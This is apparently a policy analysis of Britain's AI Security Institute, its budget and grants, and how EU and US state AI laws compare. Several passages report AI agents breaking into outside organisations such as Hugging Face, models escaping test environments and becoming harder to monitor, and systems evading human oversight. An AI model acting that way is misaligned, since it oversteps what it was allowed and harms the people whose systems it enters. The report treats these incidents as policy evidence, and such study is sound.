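The tests are getting more expensive, though. One of the institute's exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Scientists have to repeat each test many times, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If each run cost £500 in computing (an invented figure), 50 runs would cost £25,000, and testing one model on 100 such tasks would cost £2.5 million. A budget that looks comfortable now could become tight as models take on work that lasts for days.

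The gap between public and private spending is a bigger problem where the institute competes with developers for the same people and chips. It is also a problem for research into making models safe, which can require training models as well as prompting them.

For a company deciding which government to work with, it may be more relevant to compare the institute's budget with those of other public testers. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British budget. In April Anthropic gave the British institute an early Mythos model that it had withheld from the public. No other government body outside the United States received it. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its budget probably helped win that access by paying for testers whose work Anthropic valued.

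### What the Vaccine Taskforce had to offer

When ministers appointed Hogarth in June 2023, they compared his team to the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and promised him "the same agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government. They meant that he could hire and decide quickly, and he did. But the Vaccine Taskforce also depended on having billions of pounds to spend on things that companies wanted to sell.

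In the spring of 2020, nobody knew which vaccines would work. A cautious company would have finished its trials before building a production line, which could have delayed the first doses by months. To avoid that delay, the Vaccine Taskforce, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, signed advance purchase contracts. It promised to buy a set number of doses if regulators approved the vaccine, and paid some of the money up front, knowing it might not get that money back. In return, companies reserved early supplies for Britain. The National Audit Office found that by December 2020 the government had contracts for five vaccines, covering up to 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

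Such a contract can make it worthwhile for a company to build a vaccine production line before the trial results are in. Suppose the line costs £200 million, the vaccine has a 30% chance of working, and success would bring in £500 million. The expected return is £150 million, which is less than the line costs, so the company waits for the results. If the government adds £60 million that the company keeps whether or not the vaccine works, the expected return rises to £210 million and the company starts building.

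Frontier developers don't have this problem, because investors already pay for their data centres years ahead of any profit and their customers are spread across the world. The Taskforce also had no product to order from them. Its original plan to spend money on AI for public services was a little closer to the vaccine model, but the UK government wanted that spending to create opportunities for British firms.

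Vaccine makers and ministers also both wanted a working vaccine as soon as possible, whereas ministers may want a frontier AI company to slow down. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay would leave a developer £130 million worse off if it faced no threat of legislation. Compensating the developer would cost the government more than the institute's annual budget and delay only one model. It would also reward the company for building something dangerous.

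The Vaccine Taskforce is a better comparison for what the institute can offer companies besides money. It helped set up a National Health Service register of volunteers, which made it easier for companies to run trials in Britain. The institute can likewise draw on knowledge about weapons that the government holds and developers cannot buy. Even a well-funded company therefore has a reason to work with the state if it wants to know whether its model would help a terrorist.

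### The rules that came with American grants

American biologists once accepted strict safety rules without an Act of Congress. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared they might create a new disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier experiments, up to sealed laboratories with filtered air. The guidelines banned a few experiments outright, such as cloning the genes for certain lethal toxins.

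The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound institutions that took NIH money for this work, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. The NIH cut his funding. Officials could also change the rules without going back to Congress, and they relaxed them as the early fears faded.

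Private companies were outside this system. Genentech, founded in the same year as the guidelines, had venture capital and didn't need a federal grant. Companies generally said that they followed the guidelines, and from 1980 the NIH would review their plans if they asked, but it had no right to inspect them. Companies also had reasons besides funding to behave well. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s, though it passed none, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city. Because companies were under some threat of legislation throughout, their behavior is weak evidence about the effect of funding.

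The difference between Cline and Genentech was that Cline needed the money. A recipient will accept a condition if the part of the grant it could not raise elsewhere without that condition is worth more to it than the burden of complying. A university biologist in 1976 had hardly any other source of funding. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in Genentech's position, but richer. A British grant is worth almost nothing to them on this measure, because investors will supply the same sum with fewer conditions.

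### Research that companies leave underfunded

University researchers still need grants, and the institute has used grants to get more people working on safety. In May 2024, the UK government offered £8.5 million for studies of how society could adapt to AI, according to its announcement *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The following year the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The UK government announced that the fund supports work on subjects including controls that would let people monitor AI systems and intervene when the systems act on their own.

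The most ambitious programme is the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. It offers researchers computing power as well as money. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported that Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI itself. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including money from OpenAI, and had chosen some 60 projects in eight countries.

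Companies have a good reason to spend too little on alignment research: if one of them pays for a proof that a training method is safe and publishes it, its rivals benefit for free. Developers employ large alignment teams, but those teams mostly study their own company's models and have launches to prepare for. A mathematician whose idea is unusual or will take longer to develop may find it easier to get a public grant. £200,000 is a lot of money for that person, enough to hire a researcher for a couple of years.

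These grants steer academics, but they influence developers only if a company decides to use the results. The announcements so far mostly report amounts of money and numbers of projects. That is reasonable for a programme less than 18 months old, but cases where a developer changed its practice because of research the institute funded are hard to find. Inspect has had a much clearer effect and probably used only a small part of the budget.

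Public money can also limit the damage from AI without changing what developers do. HM Treasury's October package included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems, and £65 million to detect diseases and develop treatments. If a hospital has already repaired its software, the next model's hacking ability matters less.

### The government as a customer

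Britain is a small customer for frontier models, but its public sector spends around £26 billion a year on digital services and equipment. Ministers could use some of that spending as leverage by announcing that no department will buy a model unless the institute has tested it before release.

The UK government already sets some security standards through its contracts. Since 2014 it has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers basic protections such as installing security updates. A firm can refuse, but it then cannot bid for those contracts.

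A rule like this might persuade developers to give access to their models. Testing costs a developer little, so a contract would not have to be very large to make it worthwhile, especially if hospitals and councils followed the same rule. But the rule would not make a company delay a model worth billions. And if the best model failed the condition, enforcing the rule would leave civil servants with a worse one while private firms bought the better one.

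American experience suggests that an AI developer can refuse even a large customer. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, whose contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, demanded that the company drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, even when the department threatened to cut it off. The dispute also shows that government purchasing can work against safety, since the department tried to use its money to loosen a developer's restrictions.

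When Britain has offered AI companies contracts on a large scale, it has mostly targeted smaller firms. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* is for start-ups and aims to help them grow. A contract could easily decide whether one of these firms survives, so ministers could attach demanding safety conditions. But these firms don't build the models that worry the institute most.

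### When the companies fund the state

In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million between them. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies will contribute credits and access to models, not cash.

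Such credits are worth their full price only to someone who would otherwise have bought them, and they probably cost the developer much less. They could still be very useful to the lab, whose scientists need the most capable models. Under the condition that made the NIH guidelines work, the credits give the companies more leverage over the lab than the government gets over the companies. That risk is limited as long as the lab works on diseases and doesn't judge its donors' products. But the lab will advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed drugs, a market in which its donors may have an interest.

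Nvidia made a similar offer the same month, pledging $250 million of computing to British safety research. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that it would go to three university-led groups over five years. That is about £38 million a year, nearly half the institute's budget. Nvidia also sells chips to the developers whose systems these researchers will study. The universities would be foolish to turn the offer down, because few of them could afford that much computing. But they will need a plan for after the five years end, and ministers could help by promising now to replace the computing if Nvidia withdraws it.

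## What binding rules have achieved elsewhere, and whether one country's law can reach foreign developers

Unlike British ministers, the European Union and three American states have used legal authority to regulate AI developers. The record is short because only the European and Californian laws are in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on AI models for just four months. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and much of what they require is disclosure.

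| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect some whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
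| Illinois's SB 315 | Pay for an independent audit every year, among other duties | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### What the European Union demands

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Every such company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. The inclusion of fundamental rights makes the European remit wider than that of the British institute, which does not focus on bias.

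The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Under the code, a developer gives officials a safety framework and a report on each advanced model, and reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, notes that most leading Western developers signed the code but Meta did not. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. This partly answers the complaint that statutes become outdated, because experts can revise the code without amending the Act.

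One body, the Commission's AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini pointed out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that a company can be fined just for blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that officials could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission therefore has powers at the middle and upper levels of the enforcement pyramid, such as fines and recalls, that the British institute lacks.

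Legislators gave companies plenty of time to comply. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but officials could not enforce them for another year. Models on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2027 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

### Four months of European enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would not name the recipients, but said the office had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that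 he had found the office very cooperative before August. He thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. Uuk (2026) summarises the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. They also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

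British ministers could ask the same questions, and the companies might well answer, but a false answer to the Commission could cost them money. The Commission has not published the replies, so it is hard to tell how much better its information is.

The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall under these rules. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three campaign groups urged European leaders to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

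In October officials were still drafting the procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sets a five-year limit for imposing a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. EU cases normally take a long time. The first fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act came 13 months after it began to bind large technology platforms in March 2024. Four months without a fine is therefore not a sign of failure, but a fine imposed in 2028 would punish a company for a model it had probably stopped selling.

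The Act also may not cover models that escape from a testing environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test when they recently broke into Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that a company selling advanced models in Europe has to manage their risks throughout their lifecycle, which is the approach the code of practice takes. A court may eventually have to decide.

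Staffing is a more immediate problem. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the British institute has over 100 technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that the EU needs at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. The Commission has tried to bring in outside expertise through a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. Hogarth's argument that a state needs its own experts applies just as much to a state that regulates AI by law.

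The EU's difficulty in getting access to Anthropic's Mythos models shows how little a law can do before officials can enforce it. The Next Web reported that Brussels asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. An American export order then cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some companies that had tested an early version kept their access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

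The new powers, which had taken effect five weeks earlier, may have led Anthropic to act sooner. But the company had agreed in principle before the powers existed. On access alone, the British institute has so far done better than Europe's law, having tested an early Mythos model in April without any legal powers.

### California's law and the hack it missed

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company of that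 size.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way of producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, the state makes them disclose what they do, and legislators learn enough to write better rules later. This is close to Sunak's argument for learning before regulating, except that California compels companies to help. The report is sympathetic to the law, and one of its contributors has since joined Anthropic, while another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

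Under SB 53, a large developer also breaks the law if it ignores its published framework, whereas its Seoul commitments are voluntary. It can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. That would address the unexplained revisions that Zhu found in companies' safety policies, but it would not stop a company from weakening its policy. After the law passed, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

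It can be awkward to enforce rules that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Companies that write their own rules have a reason to keep them loose, and they have more reason to do so when the law enforces those rules.

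The biggest disappointment with California's SB 53 came in July. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only outside tests designed to provoke deception and only if they reveal a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that steal data and hurt nobody can easily fall outside both definitions.

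The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and SB 53 was meant to improve on that kind of voluntary openness. This weakness in the law is an argument for a better definition. A legislature could require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blames its narrowness on politics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Pho reports that Wiener still thinks the veto was a mistake. SB 1047 would have counted a model's unrequested actions as a reportable incident if they clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, which might have covered Hugging Face. Wiener started again with a smaller bill and added disclosure duties based on advice from experts Newsom had convened, according to his office's announcement,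 *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

Technology companies then lobbied over the smaller bill too, and legislators gave up safety and liability provisions afterward, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers the law protects. The strongest protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has weaker protection.

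SB 53 has had some visible effect. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it in December 2025, days before the law took effect, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois borrowed from the law. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, though there could be an investigation the public doesn't know about. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want the state to collect more information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

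### New York and Illinois

The laws in New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, about a fifth of the time California allows, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that operates in both states will probably build its procedures around the shorter deadline.

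Illinois was the first state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests in its framework, which neither Californian officials nor the public can easily do from a published document. But a company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

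These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a single federal rule.

### The risk of losing the models

On 6 December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason from Sunak's for not passing an AI law. Sunak had argued that the government did not yet understand AI well enough, while Reynolds argued that Britain is the wrong place to regulate it. He told the BBC that the country might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He rejected both a law to slow AI down and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

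In *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, Faisal (2026) reports Reynolds's reasoning that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, so a British law would restrain few of the people building them. Reynolds also thought the country needed the models to defend itself, Business Quarter reported. A law meant to protect patients would leave them worse off if attackers could use a new model to find flaws in hospital software and the hospital's defenders could not.

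Constantin cites a Guardian report that some officials also feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. That is possible, since companies give this access by choice.

Reynolds was speaking a day after the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to open their models to independent researchers before commercial release and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Metreweli was not necessarily calling for a British law, but airlines and drug companies do not treat those assessments as optional.

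Companies sometimes withhold products from places whose rules they dislike. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a new image-handling model out of the EU because it found the rules there too unpredictable. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage from British customers after the government reportedly ordered it to provide a way to access encrypted data.

Other companies have stayed and adapted. Italy's data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023, and OpenAI brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In April 2023, Britain's competition regulator blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, although both companies were American. Microsoft complained bitterly, then restructured the deal to win approval.

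Some of these demands burdened companies far more than others. Apple thought giving the government a way in would weaken a security feature it sold worldwide, whereas OpenAI only had to add notices and checks. Reynolds's warning is therefore persuasive about a law that would make companies hold back their best products, but much weaker about a duty to report accidents or lend a model to testers, which several companies already do voluntarily.

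Britain's lack of a frontier AI statute has not protected its access to models. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because of an American order. A headline in Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called this a "wake-up call". In September the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

### What the British market is worth

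Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reported. Governments routinely set such terms for foreign goods. A Japanese carmaker selling in Britain must meet British safety standards, even though British inspectors have no authority over its factories in Japan.

A government's bargaining power in this situation depends on how much the company would lose by staying away. Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million, and the EU's economy is more than five times as large. Suppose a developer sells £50 million worth of access to a new model each month. Britain provides 4% of that and the EU 20%, a little more than their shares of the world economy. British sales are then worth £2 million a month, or £24 million a year, and European sales are worth £120 million a year.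 (All the sales figures are invented.)

If British law required a government test that cost the company £2 million, or one month of its British sales, the company would comply. If the law made it wait three months before selling in Britain, that would cost it £6 million, and it would launch on time elsewhere and three months late in Britain. The delay would not change the model's effects on the rest of the world.

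Having to hold the model back everywhere for three months would cost the company £150 million. To avoid that, it would give up more than six years of British sales, but only 15 months of European ones. A larger fine would not solve Britain's problem. Parliament could set the penalty at 10% of worldwide revenue, as it did for online platforms in the Online Safety Act, but a company that earned only 4% of its revenue in Britain might prefer to leave.

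Britain could gain some of the EU's influence over developers by copying its rules. A developer that already writes a safety report for the EU could send the same report to the British government at almost no extra cost, so it would have little reason to leave Britain. Ministers would have less freedom to write their own rules. They would also copy the EU's mistakes, perhaps including the doubt over whether the law covers tests.

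Britain also has leverage over the research that foreign developers do there, not only over their sales. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A British law could apply to research done in the country whether or not the resulting model was sold there. Ministers would have to use this power carefully, because researchers can move more easily than car factories, and the government has spent years trying to attract them.

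Europe's experience so far suggests that companies will put up with disclosure duties. When the Commission's new powers took effect, Google promised to meet all applicable rules and OpenAI said it would continue working with the Commission. Bertuzzi expects the main drawback for European customers to be getting some of the most advanced models a few weeks late. That delay would be a nuisance for an office, but more serious for people defending a power station against attackers who already had the model.

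American retaliation could be a greater danger than a company's departure. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared that Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act as "an attack on US commercial interests". Britain would face the same threat with a much smaller economy. Even if a developer willingly complied with a British duty, the US government might still object.

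### Models that anyone can download

A sales ban has little force against a developer that gives its model away. When a company in China publishes an open-weight model, a British user can download it for free and run it on their own computer. The developer may have no British customers, staff or bank account, so a court could fine it but would have trouble collecting. The voluntary approach also fails here, because a developer that wants nothing from the British government has no reason to send it the model before release.

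The EU still faces this problem, even though its AI Act covers these models. The Act exempts many open-source developers from some of its paperwork, but it applies in full to models powerful enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model from the European market, but even if the developer obeyed and deleted its own copy, thousands of other copies would remain.

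Governments can regulate some of the businesses between the developer and the user. They could forbid cloud companies from hosting a dangerous model, or make a bank responsible for testing any model it builds a service on. Such rules would protect many customers, because most people use AI through a company. They would do little to stop a criminal who has a private copy of the model and enough computing power to run it.

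Metreweli wanted her proposal for testing before release to cover open-weight models too, according to Business Quarter. Such testing matters most for these models, but they are also where Britain is least able to insist on it. Only the government of the country where the developer works can reliably get the model before release.

The time lag that Reynolds mentioned helps Britain somewhat. If the best Chinese open-weight models are several months behind the best American ones, the institute can learn from an American model what criminals will be able to download later, and the government can repair its systems in the meantime. This is a good reason to want early access to American models, by law or by agreement. But a lag of only months also limits what a national law to slow AI could achieve, because the downloadable models could catch up if Britain and its allies held back their own developers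 for a year.

### The Manchester Compact

The government's answer to all these limits is the G20 agreement Burnham proposed to MPs, the "Manchester Compact". He will host the G20's leaders in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that ministers will seek this agreement before they introduce dedicated legislation at home.

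The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

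Incident reporting and independent checks could become precise duties, and the EU and the American states have already drafted versions of them. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI stays under control, as the institute's own directors told Burnham. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which would give negotiators something more specific to discuss. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

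The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the EU and the G7, but it has no permanent staff, no court and no power to make law. Its leaders endorsed a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019. In 2021 they backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, and Britain and the EU passed laws to collect it. The US Congress never did, Trump disowned the deal in 2025, and that summer the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. A British prime minister could likewise get every signature he wants on an AI agreement in Manchester and still see the most important companies exempted.

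Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both Washington and Beijing. Burnham would need Washington's consent for foreign experts to examine unreleased American models, only months after the White House asked companies to refuse British testers. He would also need a way to bind the developers, because the accord they signed at the White House in September has no penalties. Congress could provide one. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes this will make a global pact easier, although Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, warned that it would take time. Trump will still be president when the leaders meet.

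China would have to accept outside checks on its developers and hold back any open-weight model that proved too dangerous. That would be a major concession, because Chinese companies have won users around the world by offering free models while American rivals charge for theirs. Chinese law already makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security, so the state can control releases. But those rules are largely about political content, and Beijing would be wary of letting foreigners inspect its laboratories.

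Each government would also want proof that the other was complying with the agreement, because a secret training run could give a country that cheated a decisive lead. Inspectors might be able to monitor large data centres, since training a frontier model takes large amounts of electricity and many advanced chips. They would find it much harder to see what a developer does with a model it has already trained. The open letter that Uuk describes supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, but a board would have the same difficulty unless both countries gave it access.

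If either refuses, Britain could still seek a smaller agreement with the EU, Canada, Japan and others. Its members could not control what American and Chinese companies build, but they could set common terms for selling to several hundred million people. A developer would find that market much harder to abandon than Britain's alone.

Any version of the compact with legal force would need British legislation too, because a G20 declaration cannot oblige a company in London to report an accident. Ministers could therefore draft the bill while they negotiate. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants to keep the ability to introduce protections before the talks conclude.

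## Whether the institute delayed a law or prepared the ground for one

Burnham would not be the first prime minister to plan a frontier AI bill. Labour promised one before the 2024 election, and officials were drafting it by September of that year. A year later, ministers answering questions about new powers for the institute no longer mentioned the promise.

Critics can argue that the institute delayed a law because ministers could point to a respected team of scientists whenever anyone asked what they were doing about AI, and so had less need to legislate. Defenders can reply that the institute spent those years collecting the knowledge a good law needs. Both accounts could be partly true, but different evidence would support each. If the institute delayed a law, ministers should have cited it when they refused to legislate, and there should be some sign that they would otherwise have done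 so. If it helped prepare a law, its findings should appear among the reasons for legislating.

### The promise of a law

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its White Paper, the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually need laws on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured. It said it would consider binding rules for the developers of the most capable models only if existing safeguards were inadequate, ministers doubted that all the companies would keep their voluntary promises, current legal powers fell short, and ministers had a targeted remedy.

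This gave the institute a role in the plan, because its scientists were the people in government best able to judge the safeguards. But ministers set no date and appointed nobody to decide when the conditions applied. The institute cannot have caused their reluctance, since they had already declined to legislate in the White Paper of March 2023, a month before Sunak announced the Taskforce.

Labour went further in its 2024 manifesto, quoted by Ritchie, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer words but listed no AI bill. In September the Tony Blair Institute cited press reports that the science department wanted a bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but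 do not run from day to day.

The promise was firmest in January 2025, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records. Ministers agreed with the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation. They said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, and would establish the institute by Act of Parliament.

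The statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and ministers did not offer its scientists any power to demand a model. But ministers were treating the institute as worth protecting by law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were using it to avoid legislating.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Six months later, a parliamentarian asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation". She cited the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's growth strategy for AI, to support leaving most systems to existing regulators. She did not mention the institute's work, the consultation or the statutory footing.

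Baroness Lloyd's answer in October 2025 fits the delay account better. Asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, she first described its research into cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. She then listed laws that already applied to AI, such as those on data protection, competition and equality. The research has no bearing on whether the institute should have legal powers, so an uncharitable reader would say she offered it in place of an answer. But this is only one short reply, and officials probably drafted it from standard lines.

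Both ministers said existing regulators should deal with *most* AI systems. Labour's promise had concerned a handful of companies, so neither minister gave a reason for dropping it.

In 2026 eWeek reported that Britain was considering a narrower law requiring developers to have models tested before release, but no bill followed. Narayan's evidence to MPs that July is the clearest case of a minister using the institute's success to argue against legislation. He said Britain was getting access to models through expertise, without a statute. When Reynolds rejected compulsory testing in December, he instead cited the risk of losing access to the models.

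Pressure for a law grew in September. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about news that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years.

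According to Breese, Narayan responded at the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on copied material without permission can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and it is usually up to the owners to sue. Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid, cited the case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Location is a bigger problem for Narayan's argument, because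 the agents that alarmed people that autumn came from American companies, and British copyright law does not stop anyone from training a model in California.

### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Two weeks later, ministers found a bill they could use, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems behind essential services. The bill was not about AI developers, and it was moving slowly. POST, Parliament's science advice office, notes that it was at report stage in the Commons in May 2026 and that MPs had carried it over into a new session.

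The bill toughens the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They must report serious attacks within 24 hours. Regulators can also designate a "critical supplier". In the version ministers introduced in November 2025, the supplier had to sell directly to a regulated organisation and rely on computer networks to do so. An incident on those networks also had to be able to cause disruption serious enough to affect the economy or daily life.

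On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. They also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, and tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment modestly, as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act, would follow.

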